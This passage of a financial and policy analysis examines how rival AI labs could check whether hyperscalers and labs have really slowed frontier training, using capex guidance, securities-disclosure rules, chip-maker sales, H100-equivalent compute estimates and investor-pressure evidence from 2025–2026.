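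| "We have slowed down" | Earnings call | No safe harbor for a present fact; investors must show that it mattered, that executives knew it was false or were reckless, and that it cost them money |
| "We have slowed down" | Quarterly or annual report | As on a call, but the chief executive and chief financial officer also certify the report and face criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one |
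| A false figure for past spending | Audited annual accounts | As in other reports, and an outside auditor has also checked the accounts |

A rival should therefore trust "we have slowed" more than "we will slow", even if the same executive says both on the same call.

SEC rules also forbid half-truths, which are true statements that mislead by leaving out facts. A company that said it had paused training at one site without disclosing that it had moved the work to another could break the law, even though its statement was true. Complete silence is safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main antifraud rule. A company that restarted training without announcing it might not be liable under that rule, unless its earlier statements implied that the pause was continuing.

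Only people who bought or sold the company's securities can sue under the antifraud rule, so a lab that slowed its own training because it believed a competitor's false announcement would have no claim. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances as too general for investors to rely on. Amodei's listing-day promise to pace training for as long as safety requires includes no amount or date, so investors would struggle to enforce it. A more precise promise would be easier to enforce, though antitrust law limits what a company can safely tell its competitors.

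### Two years of forecasts

The table compares forecast spending with actual spending, in billions of dollars. Most of the forecasts come from Fitzgerald, and Microsoft's result for fiscal 2026 comes from Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026).

| Company and year | January or February | July | October | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
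| Amazon, 2025 | About 100 | About 118 (implied) | About 125 | About 130 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | About 75 | About 85 | 91–93 | 91.4 |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 66–72 | 70–72 | 72.2 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | None | Under 140 (implied) | Over 140 (implied) | Over 145 |
| Amazon, 2026 | About 200 | About 220 | About 220 | About 179 by September |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 132 by September |
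| Meta, 2026 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 86 by September |
| Microsoft, 2026 | None | About 175 | About 170 | About 118 by September |

The September figures for Amazon and Microsoft are estimates based on the four companies' combined spending and Microsoft's forecasts. Microsoft (2026) gave its first dollar forecast for calendar 2026 spending, roughly $190 billion, on its April call. The forecast later fell to $170 billion, mostly because of the July change in lease accounting.

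The early forecasts of 2025 capital spending were much too low. Amazon spent about 30% more than it first forecast, Alphabet 22% more, and Meta 16% more than the middle of its first range. By October, all three forecasts were within about 4% of the final result. All three companies raised their forecasts again in 2026, by 10–11% between the start of the year and July. A company that chose restraint might leave its forecast unchanged, and a rival that looked only for lowered forecasts would miss it.

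Forecasts usually change by less from one quarter to the next. In April 2026 Alphabet raised its range to $180–190 billion and Meta raised its to $125–145 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*). Across twelve quarterly updates since October 2025, counting Microsoft's accounting change as zero, the median change was about 3% and the largest was 8%. Microsoft's October cut was the only reduction.

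Some of the ranges are wider than a typical revision. Alphabet's is $10 billion wide, or about 5% of its forecast. Meta's narrowed from $20 billion in January (16%) to $15 billion in July (11%) and $10 billion in October (7%). Meta could still drop from the top of its October range to the bottom, a cut equal to more than a quarter of what it spent in the third quarter, without missing its forecast. Amazon and Microsoft each give a single approximate figure, so outsiders have to guess how far the result could differ from it.

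A cut of about 10% would stand out because it would be larger than any revision in the sample. That is about $14 billion for Meta, $17 billion for Microsoft, $20 billion for Alphabet and $22 billion for Amazon. Even a cut that large would not prove restraint. In April 2025, *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, 2025) predicted that hyperscalers would spend 20–30% less in 2026 as their capex returned to its historical share of revenue. The prediction was badly wrong, but it shows that an analyst could expect a cut two or three times as large for purely commercial reasons.

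The timing of a cut also matters. A 10% cut announced in January is spread over twelve months, but one announced in late October must come almost entirely from the last quarter. For Microsoft, that would remove about a third of its remaining spending for the year. A rival should therefore compare a late cut with the unspent part of the forecast, allowing for larger forecasting errors over a single quarter. Microsoft forecast $30 billion for the September quarter of 2025 and spent $34.9 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025), 16% more than forecast. A year later, it forecast more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, about 10% less.

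An unchanged forecast can also imply a large drop in spending. Amazon has kept its forecast at about $220 billion, although Fitzgerald's totals suggest that it had already spent about $179 billion by September. That figure includes finance leases, which the forecast leaves out. Allowing for this and for sale proceeds, Amazon could spend only about $41–50 billion in the fourth quarter and still meet its forecast, at least a third less than it spent in the third. It will probably exceed the forecast, as it did in 2025. If it matches its third-quarter spending, it will finish the year near $250 billion.

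Meta's forecast is more likely to cause a false alarm. To reach its range, Meta has to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter, after spending $34.9 billion in the third. If its spending grows by 12%, as it did in the third, it will finish about $10 billion below the range without having decided to slow down.

### Microsoft's October cut

On 28 October 2026 Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for the calendar year from $175 billion to about $170 billion. Amy Hood attributed the cut to late deliveries of third-party capacity. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* says the delayed deals are contracts under which Microsoft rents AI processors from outside providers. A late delivery delays the start of any finance lease, which moves the lease's capex into a later period.

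The cut mostly reflected underspending that had already happened. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had forecast for the September quarter, which is the size of the annual cut. The annual forecast left about $52 billion for October to December both before and after the revision, so the company had not lowered its plans for the rest of the year.

Other details from the October call suggest that Microsoft was not holding back. It spent roughly $34 billion on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from $27 billion in the previous quarter, though higher memory and storage prices explain some of the increase. These assets' share of capex rose from two thirds to about three quarters. Microsoft also said that it was spending more on computing for research and development, that it had recently finished the first stage of training a new base model, and that customer demand still exceeded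 supply. It expects capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027.

A company that wanted to hide its restraint from investors might also blame its suppliers, so a rival should check the explanation against other accounts. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) names two possible suppliers, CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out AI computing. Microsoft is a major customer of CoreWeave and has a contract worth nearly $20 billion with Nebius. If the delays are real, some of Microsoft's suppliers should report late sites and revenue pushed into 2027, and Microsoft's own spending should catch up by June. If neither happens, its explanation will look much weaker. For now, the cut is so small and the explanation so plausible that the likelihood ratio is about 1.

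Rivals should also check which year a forecast covers. UDN assigns the $170 billion first to the fiscal year ending in June 2027 and later to calendar 2027, but Hood was talking about calendar 2026. If the figure covered the fiscal year, spending would have to fall by about 25% in the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects it to rise.

### Forecasts without a number

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", but neither gives a figure. A year earlier, according to Fitzgerald, Alphabet predicted "a significant increase" for 2026, and Amazon said only that its spending would increase. Alphabet now expects to spend about 119% more in 2026 than in 2025, and Amazon about 69% more.

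Such loose wording can hide a great deal of restraint. Suppose Alphabet had planned to double its capex to $400 billion in 2027 but decided to slow down and spend only $260 billion. That would still be 30% more than in 2026, so its executives could honestly repeat that capex would increase significantly, and outsiders would not see that the plan had been cut by $140 billion.

Press reports sometimes give a figure that the company has not. UDN puts Alphabet's 2027 capex above $300 billion, but in the statement it quotes, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi gives no figure and promises details with the fourth-quarter results. Since April, Alphabet has predicted a significant increase, so details that no longer included one would be more informative than a repeat of that prediction.

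A company can also decline to give a number. In July, Microsoft said only that its capex would grow in the year to June 2027. Companies often have ordinary reasons for saying little. For example, many US companies withdrew their forecasts in early 2020 because they could not predict the effects of the pandemic. If a restrained company stopped giving guidance, a rival could easily mistake its restraint for uncertainty.

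A company may reverse even a clear forecast of slower spending. In July 2025, Microsoft predicted that its capex would grow more slowly in the coming fiscal year than in the one just ended. Three months later it predicted faster growth, and capex eventually rose by more than the previous year's 58%. A rival that relaxed in July would have had to reconsider by October. Waiting for results that showed a slowdown would have been wiser, but the rival would then have lost most of the early warning that makes guidance useful.

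### If companies report twice a year

The SEC's proposal for twice-yearly reporting, issued in May 2026 and still pending in late November, would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report on a new Form 10-S. Guidance might still arrive as quickly as it does now, because companies that chose the new form could publish quarterly results through Form 8-K, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*. Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) reports that speakers at an October conference thought large companies might keep doing so because analysts would object if they stopped. Companies that often raise money may also need auditor-reviewed quarterly figures. Both reasons apply to the hyperscalers, so most of them would probably keep quarterly calls.

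Rivals would have to wait longer to check the guidance. An earnings release does not need the officers' certifications or the full notes on leases and commitments that a quarterly report contains. For a company whose financial year follows the calendar, certified figures for July to September would arrive with the annual report around 1 March instead of by 9 November. A company that falsely claimed in September to have cut its spending would have nearly four more months before it had to certify figures that might expose the lie. Forecasts made in January for the whole year would be less affected, because the annual report's due date would not change.

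Another SEC proposal could matter more for newly listed AI labs. Under current rules, the largest companies must have an auditor attest to the internal controls they use to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. According to Mondaq, the proposal would apply this requirement only to large companies that have been reporting for at least 60 months. If so, Anthropic would be exempt until late 2031, although auditors would still check its annual financial statements. A&O Shearman cautions that the SEC's changes may not outlast the current administration, so a company might gain these exemptions in 2027 and lose them a few years later.

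## Converting dollars into training compute

A company that cut its capex forecast by 10% would stand out, but it could still install more computing power than the year before and train larger models. The amount of computing a dollar buys changes each year, new machines come into use months after the company orders them, and frontier training uses only part of their running time. A rival that wants to know whether training has slowed therefore has to convert the dollars into computing power.

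### One quarter at Alphabet

Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026 is the easiest to convert, because the company discloses the share of infrastructure spending that went to servers. The usual unit for the result is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The conversion is approximate, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

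Alphabet said that the "vast majority" of the $51.4 billion went on technical infrastructure. If that means 95%, and 65% of it went on servers and networking, as Alphabet says, the company spent about $31.7 billion on them. Some of those servers run Search, email and ordinary cloud storage. Alphabet doesn't publish the share used for AI, so the 80% used below is a guess.

The price of an H100-equivalent is also uncertain, but public figures give a rough upper limit for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished chips and shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Broadcom's total AI chip revenue for its fiscal third quarter was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If the two quarters roughly match, Google paid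 Broadcom at most about $8,400 per H100-equivalent, excluding the rest of the server.

The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which describes $34.5 billion of debt raised to buy just over one gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. If a gigawatt powers 800,000 to 1 million TPUs, complete systems cost $14,000–17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google probably pays less for chips it designed, but it also buys from Nvidia. A reasonable central figure is $12,000.

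The last two steps estimate how much of the new computing power goes to frontier training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Google had the equivalent of about 4 million running at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so DeepMind's share was around 40%. DeepMind doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, and Anthropic was estimated to use at least 66% of its own for research, training and internal use in early 2026.

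| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure, share of capex | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Servers and networking (65% of that) | $30.1 billion | $31.7 billion | $32.7 billion |
| Share of servers and networking used for AI | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $18,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Computing power bought, in H100-equivalents | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 3.3 million |
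| DeepMind's share | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| Part of DeepMind's share used for frontier training | 40% | 50% | 66% |
| Added for frontier training, in H100-equivalents | 0.12 million | 0.42 million | 1.4 million |

The highest result is about twelve times the lowest, but reaching either extreme would require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the likely range is about 0.2 to 0.8 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from DeepMind's share and chip prices, neither of which Alphabet discloses.

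A rough check using electricity gives a similar total for the computing power bought. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts. That capacity would support 1.2 million H100-equivalents if it held as many per gigawatt as OpenAI's data centers did in late 2025, or 2.6–3.2 million if Alphabet filled it with new TPUs.

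The calculation also assumes that Alphabet divides new chips the way it divides its existing ones. It could instead give all the new chips to cloud customers, or all of them to DeepMind. If DeepMind's share of new chips fell from 40% to 30%, the computing power added for frontier training would fall by a quarter without any change in capex.

### When prices move

The amount of compute a company buys equals its spending divided by the price per unit. If spending falls 10% and the price falls 30%, the company buys about 29% more compute (0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.29).

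The usual trend is a little slower than that. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the price of a unit of computing power falls by about 23%. On that trend, a company that cut its chip budget by 10% would still buy 17% more computing power than the year before. Its purchases would stay level if it cut the budget by 23%, and even then its total computing power would grow.

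Some prices rose in 2026. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion budget to higher memory and component prices, so the same equipment would have cost $165 billion without the increases. If Microsoft had kept its budget at $165 billion, it would have bought about 13% less equipment, and outsiders would have seen no cut. Meta also cited component prices when it raised its forecast in April, Tom's Hardware reports. Unless a company discloses how much of an increase is due to higher prices, as Microsoft did, a rival can't tell how much of it will buy extra machines.

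Memory has such a large effect because it makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If memory prices rose 20% and nothing else changed, the components would cost about 13% more.

Labs that rent their computing face a different price. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 the hourly rent for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. A lab that signed new contracts at those rents and kept its budget constant would get 23% less computing. If it increased its budget by 30%, it might look as if it were speeding up, even though it would be getting the same amount of computing as before.

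Counting chips avoids the problem of prices, but it can understate growth in computing power because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

A lab can also get more from the machines it already has. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its computing power grew only 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI. If a lab's customers don't use up a gain like that, it can move chips from serving them to training without buying more.

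### From signature to training run

Anthropic's arrangements with Google show how long the first stage can take. In April 2026 Anthropic signed for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity that will start to arrive in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Machines from an earlier deal are already arriving. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, financed partly by $34.5 billion of debt for its TPU systems. Lenders release the debt in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. About 30% of the debt would then still be undrawn, more than a year and a half after the announcement, because the remaining equipment would not have arrived.

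Those purchases won't appear in Anthropic's capex as they happen, because a separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic. A rival would have to look for them in Anthropic's lease commitments and in Broadcom's sales.

Delivered chips then have to wait for racks, power, cooling and testing. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it had cut this to weeks. BTW Media reports that Microsoft cut the time between delivery and use by nearly 50% in its largest regions in the year to June 2026. Faster installation gives a company more working computing power for a while without extra spending, so it could briefly hide a fall in purchases.

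The lag is longer when measured from the chip maker's accounts, because Nvidia may record a sale to a server manufacturer before the data center receives the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's sales and OpenAI's use of the chips. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide. About 16 million of those were running if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

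With the same lag, the machines Alphabet was running at the end of September 2026 would mostly be those it had bought by March or June. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's quarterly capex as $35.7 billion in the first quarter, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third. If Alphabet had stopped buying chips on 1 October, its working computing power would probably have kept growing into 2027.

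Training and testing a model adds more time before the public sees it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) matched labs' research spending in each period with the models they released one quarter later.

A slowdown in chip buying could take more than a year to show up in capex. Suppose a company decides on 1 December 2026 to buy fewer chips for training, but can't cancel its existing orders. If those orders keep arriving for three months, April to June 2027 is the first full quarter with fewer deliveries, and the company reports it in late July, about eight months after the decision. If they keep arriving for a year, the first such quarter is January to March 2028, and the company reports it almost 17 months after the decision. Cash capex could take another quarter to fall, since companies often pay after delivery.

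A drop in capex soon after a company announces a slowdown is suspicious, because the company probably cut its orders months before the announcement, or its suppliers delivered late. A quick drop is more plausible if the company can reduce its chip orders at short notice, but a rival should still ask when the company cut them.

### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run from the amount of arithmetic it involves, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

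cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The largest training run listed in Epoch AI's summary of its research is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu use a peak chip speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization (the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches), the run would take about 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu's ranges of 15–35% for utilization and $1.50–3.00 for the hourly price give a cost of $0.6–2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more.

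Today's largest training runs may be several times bigger than Grok 4's. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would cost about $4.3 billion if chips had become 30% more cost-effective since Grok 4 was trained.

Final training runs are also a small part of what labs spend on research computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese labs that went public in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax (about 12% without its video models). Three companies are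 a small sample, and the estimates have wide margins of error. But if the pattern holds at today's frontier labs, a lab that canceled every final run for a year would free only 10–20% of its research computing, and its researchers could easily use that for experiments.

The table compares these costs with Alphabet's capex forecast for 2026, which has a midpoint of $200 billion and a range $10 billion wide.

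| Item | Cost | Share of Alphabet's 2026 capex | Compared with the $10 billion range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | $1.1 billion | 0.6% | About a tenth |
| Run five times as large | $4.3 billion | 2% | Less than half |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2025 | About $8 billion | 4% | Four fifths |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2026 | About $25 billion | 12.5% | Two and a half times |

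The OpenAI figures are half of its reported computing costs of $16 billion in 2025 and half of the $50 billion it planned for 2026, assuming research takes the same share in both years. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research computing at $4.1 billion in 2025, compared with $2.7 billion for serving customers.

Even the smallest percentage in the table overstates what a rival could see, because a company that cancels a run on its own chips saves little more than the cost of electricity, and it doesn't need new chips to start one. If DeepMind had put all of its estimated computing power at the end of 2025 into a single run at 25% utilization, it could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about 15 days.

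Cutting chip purchases for training would save more, but the cut still might not be visible in capex figures. On the central estimate, about $5.1 billion of Alphabet's third-quarter capex, or 10%, went to AI servers for frontier training. If Alphabet halved that amount and changed nothing else, its capex would fall by about $2.5 billion a quarter, or about $10 billion a year, which could fit within the company's guidance range.

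If a lab gave up a large planned expansion, the effect on its suppliers could be much bigger, because they pay for the machines up front and recover the money in rent over several years. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If it averaged 1.25 gigawatts, the $16 billion bill comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. Building a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, so suppliers spend about three dollars of capex for each dollar of yearly rent. Had OpenAI kept its research computing at $8 billion in 2026 instead of letting it grow to $25 billion, its suppliers could have avoided roughly $50 billion of construction, or about 7% of the four largest US spenders' expected total for the year. That saving would be spread over several companies and more than one year, and only if no other customer wanted the capacity.

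### Checking buyers against chip makers

A rival can also use chip makers' accounts to check whether a buyer has cut back. If Microsoft reports lower spending on processors, Nvidia's sales to Microsoft should fall too. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter but doesn't break it down by named customer.

Epoch AI fills the gap by taking analysts' estimates of each hyperscaler's share and adjusting them to fit the hyperscalers' own capex. It recently raised its estimate of Meta's share this way. The results help estimate how many chips each company has, but a rival shouldn't treat them as independent confirmation of a buyer's capex, because they are partly based on it.

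The disclosure rule that revealed SpaceX's "Customer B" also applies to Nvidia. Nvidia reported that two unnamed customers provided 23% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. But Nvidia counts only its direct buyers as customers, and these are often manufacturers that build servers for several cloud companies. If Microsoft canceled an order and Meta took the chips through the same manufacturer, the manufacturer's share of Nvidia's revenue would stay the same.

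Supply commitments indicate demand further into the future. Nvidia discloses how much it has promised to buy from suppliers, and a sharp fall would suggest that it expects lower demand across its market. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, Google and many others, publishes its revenue every month, so its figures would probably be the first to show a broad fall, although they also include chips for phones and other products. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It points out that Nvidia and AMD report their stocks of unsold chips in dollars rather than units, which adds to the uncertainty.

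Broadcom's revenue forecast is the best available check on Alphabet's capex guidance. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in its fourth quarter, 30% more than in its third. Alphabet's guidance implies that its capex will rise by 23–42% over roughly the same period. The two forecasts are similar enough to make a hidden cut at Alphabet unlikely, but the comparison is imperfect because Broadcom has other customers, including OpenAI.

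Google also orders many TPUs for other companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed a large increase in orders for 2026 to Google's decision to sell TPU systems to outside customers, and expected Anthropic alone to want at least 1 million chips. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet's results don't explain the whole increase, but if all of it were TPU systems at $12,000 per H100-equivalent, it would equal about 0.9 million H100-equivalents not counted in capex. Broadcom's sales could therefore keep rising even if DeepMind received fewer chips.

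When chips are scarce, one buyer's cut may not affect a chip maker's sales. Suppose a company can make 1 million chips a quarter and has orders for 1.3 million. If a restrained lab cancels 200,000, orders fall to 1.1 million, but the company still sells all 1 million, and the canceled chips go to buyers further down the queue. The 2026 market looked much like this. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capex wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. Broadcom and its financial partners plan more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. A buyer that gave up its place would therefore probably be replaced quickly, as Microsoft was when it dropped its leases in 2025.

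A slowdown by several labs at once would be easier to detect in chip makers' accounts, but purchases by other buyers could still mask part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they all cut back, chip makers' revenue would fall only after the chip makers had worked through their waiting lists and orders had dropped below what they could produce. Rents for AI chips would probably fall sooner, as labs offered their spare capacity to other companies.

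## Allowing for investor pressure

A company that really has bought fewer chips may have done so to please its shareholders, so how much a spending cut reveals about restraint depends on what investors want. If they dislike heavy spending, a cut may raise the share price, which gives even an unrestrained company a good reason to make one. If they would see a cut as weakness and sell, a company needs another strong motive to cut spending.

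The probabilities in the earlier invented example of an unexplained capex cut would depend on what investors want. This table uses the figures from that example for the case where investors have no strong preference, and its other figures are also invented.

| What investors want | Restrained company cuts | Unrestrained company cuts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of restraint after a cut (5% prior) |
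|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spending | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 11% |
| No strong preference | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 17% |
| Higher spending | 0.40 | 0.06 | 6.7 | 26% |

In late 2026 the first row fits best. In Bank of America's November survey of 169 investors, a record 38% thought companies were overinvesting, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

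The same survey gives a rough check on the 0.30, because 52% of the investors expected a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. That share isn't a probability, but treating it as one gives each of five hyperscalers about a 14% chance of cutting if they decide independently, and a 52% chance if they all respond to the same pressure and cut together.

### How share prices reacted

Companies announce capex alongside revenue, profit and much else, so a fall in the share price may have little to do with spending.

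| Results published | Company | Capex news | Other news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Meta | Raised the bottom of its 2025 range by $4 billion and predicted faster growth in 2026 | Revenue up 26%; one-off tax charge of nearly $16 billion | Down 11% |
| 29 April 2026 | Meta | Raised its 2026 range by $10 billion | Revenue up 33%; first fall in daily users | Down about 9% |
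| 29 April 2026 | Alphabet | Raised its 2026 range by $5 billion | Cloud revenue up 63% | Up almost 7% after hours |
| 29 July 2026 | Meta | Raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion | Free cash flow down 91% | Down 7.5% |
| 21 October 2026 | Meta | Raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion | Revenue up 26%; negative free cash flow; $9.9 billion legal charge | Down nearly 7% |
| 28 October 2026 | Alphabet | Forecast unchanged | Revenue and profit below expectations; negative free cash flow | Down 12.6% |
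| 28 October 2026 | Microsoft | Lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion | Revenue and profit above expectations | Down 0.2% |
| 29 October 2026 | Amazon | Forecast unchanged | Revenue and profit below expectations; negative free cash flow | Down about 7% |

Meta is the best evidence that investors punish spending, since its shares fell after four increases in its spending forecast even though revenue was growing quickly. But other bad news accompanied each increase. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026) reports that JPMorgan downgraded Meta in April because it couldn't see clearly how the company's AI products would make money.

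Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts market commentary, reports that Meta's shares rose by as much as 4% after its October 2026 results, then lost almost all of that gain after its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the call that evening that adding users to its AI agent, Muse, would require significant investment. Investors already knew the revenue by then, so they were probably reacting to future costs.

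Alphabet's rise in April shows that investors will accept higher capex if they think it is paying off. Gerut attributes the difference between Alphabet and Meta that evening to Google's cloud growth. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its investors had less evidence that customers would pay for the new machines.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) dates the whole loss to a single Thursday, but Meta had reported the week before and Amazon did not report until after the market closed that day. Alphabet lost $482 billion on 29 October, more than half of the total, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordras på Wall Street*.

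Unexpectedly high capex can't explain Alphabet's fall, because the company spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, less than the $55.1 billion analysts had expected (Asianet Newsable, *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*). The bigger surprise was search revenue, which grew 12%, compared with the 15% analysts expected (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Spending probably still mattered, because investors worry more about heavy spending when the business that funds it is slowing. But nobody can say how much of the $482 billion loss a lower capex forecast would have prevented.

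Microsoft's October cut is the closest to a direct test. Its shares rose about 4% that evening but closed slightly down the next day, when the Nasdaq fell 1.4%. Microsoft did a little better than the market, but it had also beaten expectations for revenue and profit. In July its shares had risen nearly 9% after hours when lease accounting lowered its forecast by $15 billion. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* links that rise to the fastest cloud growth in four years. Neither case shows that investors rewarded the lower forecast itself.

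Market-wide falls are even harder to interpret. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In July, seven of the largest technology companies lost $787 billion in one day. *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) cites uncertainty about the Iran war as well as AI spending.

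A large cut could also frighten investors who say they want one. CNA attributes recent falls in technology shares partly to worries that data center spending might slow. When Microsoft reported low capex in October, shares in its suppliers CoreWeave and Nebius each fell by about 6%. In *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*, Buchbinder (2026) wrote in February that too much capex could harm shareholders, but too little could suggest that a company had lost confidence in AI. Investors might welcome a 5% cut and panic at a 30% one, so the larger cut would be better evidence of restraint, both because of its size and because the company would be risking a fall in its share price.

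### Research on investment and investors

*Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (McConnell and Muscarella, 1985) studied several hundred capital budget announcements that US companies made between 1975 and 1981. It compared each company's share price change over two days with the change predicted from the wider market's movement. Industrial companies' shares did about 1.3% better than predicted after an announced increase and about 1.8% worse after a decrease. Utilities' shares showed no clear reaction. If the industrial result held for AI companies, cutting capex would lower their share prices, which would make a cut a fairly informative signal of restraint.

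Oil exploration was the exception. Investors marked down oil companies that raised their exploration budgets and marked up those that cut them. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that these companies had more cash than good projects and were wasting it on drilling. Investors who think AI companies are overspending may treat them the same way. The study is old and the budgets were much smaller, but it shows that investors can reward a cut instead of punishing it when they lose confidence in the spending.

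In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, Titman, Wei and Xie (2004) measured US companies' capex as a share of sales between 1973 and 1996, and compared it with each company's own average over the previous three years. The fifth of companies with the largest increases went on to earn their shareholders about 2% a year less than the fifth with the smallest increases. The gap was wider among companies with high cash flow and little debt, which had more freedom to overspend. It disappeared in the late 1980s, when managers who wasted money risked a hostile takeover.

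Alphabet more than doubled its capex in 2026, so it would probably fall in the top fifth. A board that knew this research might cut spending before its share price fell, even if it had no concern about safety. But the result is an average across thousands of companies, and it can't show whether AI spending in particular will disappoint or how investors would react on the day of a cut.

The most direct evidence about managers comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 80% said they would reduce discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project to do so, even if that sacrificed some value. These figures are self-reported, but executives had little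 reason to exaggerate such behavior, so the true figures may be higher.

Those executives were trying to protect earnings, whereas AI investors in 2026 are at least as worried about cash as about earnings. The two pressures affect different spending. If a company buys $1 billion less of servers with a five-year life, it saves $1 billion of cash but reduces depreciation by only $50 million in the first full quarter. If it can stop renting $1 billion of computing for training, its pretax profit rises by the full $1 billion. Pressure on cash flow should therefore lead hyperscalers to cut capex, while pressure on earnings could lead a lab to cut frontier training. A rival would then see a real slowdown in training that was caused by earnings pressure rather than restraint.

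### Cash, lenders and share sales

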